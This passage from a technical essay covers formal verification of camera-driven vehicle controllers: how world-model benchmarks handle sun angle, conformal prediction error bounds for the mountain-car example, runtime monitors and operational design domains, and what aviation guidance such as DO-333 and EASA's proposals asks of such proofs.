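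A reported failure may therefore depend on the sun jumping during the run. Akinwande and colleagues found failing runs in 3,498 cells of the colour benchmark, but they don't specify whether the sun stays fixed in those runs. This matters for at most a few hundred cells, because most of the others are in the roughly one third of the grid where even full braking comes too late in any light. One test is to replay each failing start with the sun fixed at every whole degree of altitude, which takes 91 runs per start. A failure in any of these runs would show that a jumping sun isn't necessary. If none fails, there could still be a failure at an altitude between two whole degrees or from another start in the cell.

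One could also remove the extra freedom by making the sun's altitude a third state variable that stays constant during a run. Dividing it into ten intervals would turn 10,000 cells into 100,000, and within each cell the altitude could vary by only 9° instead of 90°. The proof would no longer cover sudden changes in light, such as when a car enters a tunnel. The original model isn't reliable there either, because its training images show only steady sunlight.

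The same issue arises in the taxiing benchmark, where the generated view may jump to another part of the runway between pictures.

### Measuring the error

The most direct way to check a model is to compare it with recordings. To cover the real camera, a proof needs a limit on how far the control action for a generated image can differ from the action for the real one, and average errors don't give such a limit. For their colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues plot the median distance estimate and the range that contains the middle half of the estimates, which leaves out the largest errors. Their test set has 2,487 frames, but these come from only 50 drives, and neighbouring frames look almost the same, so the frames aren't independent. If no frame had an error above some limit, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 6 percent of drives contain a larger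 error. If the frames were independent, we could conclude that fewer than about 0.12 percent of frames have one. Both figures would apply only to that simulated town.

### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a sample of recorded runs into an error limit that holds with a chosen probability. For perception errors, it works as follows:

1. Record N runs and note the largest perception error in each.
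2. Sort these N values from smallest to largest.
3. Take the value in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit.

A new run then stays within the limit throughout with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the limit is the 95th smallest of the runs' largest errors. If the new run comes from the same source as the others, its largest error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the first 95. The errors can follow any distribution, and errors within a run can depend on each other, whereas a Markov chain of independent errors rules out that dependence.

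If the network is accurate in some states and poor in others, a single error limit is looser than necessary where the network is accurate. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the state space into M regions and computes a limit for each. Each limit may fail with probability α/M, so the probability that any of them fails is at most α. More regions let the limits fit the errors more closely, but each limit must then hold with higher probability. With 1,500 runs and α = 0.05, the limit for a single region is the 1,426th smallest value. With seven regions, each limit is the 1,491st smallest, so only nine runs lie above it.

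They tested this on the mountain car, with a network that estimates the car's position from blurred 400 × 600 images. They simulated 4,000 runs of up to 90 steps, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the limits, and 2,000 for testing. The search for regions gives extra weight to errors early in a run, because these have the most time to grow. Verisig then computes the reachable sets, treating each region's limit as a worst-case error. The table compares the results with an existing method whose limits depend on the time step instead of the state. The car's position has a range of 1.8.

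| Error limits | Widest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One region | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| Time-based | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

The optimised regions make the widest set about half as wide as time-based limits do, but take five times as long. When a reachable set overlaps several regions, the verifier has to follow each case separately.

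The advantage shrank in a later comparison in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025). Tuning the time-based limits on 200 runs instead of 100 reduced that method's widest set to 0.177, so the set from seven regions was 35 percent narrower, down from 49 percent. In the test runs, the errors stayed within the limits 95.2 percent of the time for seven regions and 94.2 percent for the time-based method. The total computing times were 256 and 48 hours, respectively.

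These sets depend on the assumptions that the equations of motion are exact, that the controller receives the car's true speed, and that new runs have the same controller, starting distribution and image conditions as the recorded ones. The runs used to compute the limits contain the same blur as the test runs. Waite and colleagues present the blur as a test of unfamiliar conditions because they trained the network without it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can measure a network's errors under new conditions, but not that the limits still hold if conditions change after the measurement. They leave the step from simulation to a deployed system to future work.

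The safety guarantee also covers only 95 percent of runs drawn at random, and the remaining 5 percent could all come from the same few starting positions. Reducing that uncovered share, α, requires far more data. With seven regions, a finite limit needs at least 7/α − 1 runs, which is 139 for α = 0.05 but about seven million for α = one in a million.

### Monitors during operation

A monitor checks an assumption while the vehicle is running. Perception contracts are hard to monitor because the true state is unknown during operation. Mitra and colleagues describe a partial solution that uses the contract to infer a range of possible true states from the network's estimate. If a contract allows errors of up to 0.6 m and the network estimates an offset of 1 m, the true offset lies between 0.4 and 1.6 m, and a recovery action can be chosen to suit that whole range. This helps the vehicle recover,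 but it doesn't detect a broken contract.

A second sensor can sometimes reveal that the camera's estimate violates the contract. Suppose a satellite receiver's estimate is always within 1 m of the true position. If the camera's estimate differs from the receiver's by more than 1.6 m, the camera's estimate violates the contract. A smaller difference doesn't show that the contract holds, because the two errors may be in the same direction.

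Conditions such as light are easier to monitor. Mitra and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with a wide range of conditions, builds a perception contract for them and narrows the range until the contract leads to a proof. The result is an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the vehicle is meant to operate. Researchers used this procedure to find ranges of ambient light and sun angle for automated landing. A vehicle can work out the sun's altitude from its position and the time, then check whether a proof covers that angle.

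No list of conditions includes everything that could make a network err, so some monitors check for images unlike the training data. *CoDANN II*, a report by the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a company that develops camera systems for aircraft, covers such images in its safety assessment. It also discusses run-time monitoring for a network that detects air traffic.

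A monitor also has to react early enough. At 30 m/s, the braking car needs about 57 m to stop, so a warning 40 m from the obstacle comes too late.

### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation has rules for using proofs as safety evidence. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, adapts the software standards for aircraft and ground systems to projects that use formal methods. According to the slides for *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), DO-333 applies only when a developer submits formal analysis in place of some testing.

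Under DO-333, developers must describe and justify the assumptions behind each formal analysis, such as those about the computer or the range of the input data. Developers may prove a property of the source code, but they must then show that it still holds for the program that runs on the aircraft, which they can do by tracing the requirements from the source code to that program. A camera proof needs a similar argument to connect the modelled camera with the real one, but the real camera gives developers no code to trace to. *DO-333 Case Studies*, which NASA commissioned from Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012, describes an expectation that developers would need guidance beyond DO-333 even for conventional software.

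Regulators are still developing rules for neural networks. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026.

EASA's approach also uses operational design domains, including one for the machine-learning part of a system. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds little guidance on how to translate assumptions about the whole system's operation into requirements for that part, and no regulatory guidelines yet on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives. A developer who submits a proof about a camera-driven aircraft would therefore have to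 justify both the choice of method and the claim that the proof's model matches the aircraft.
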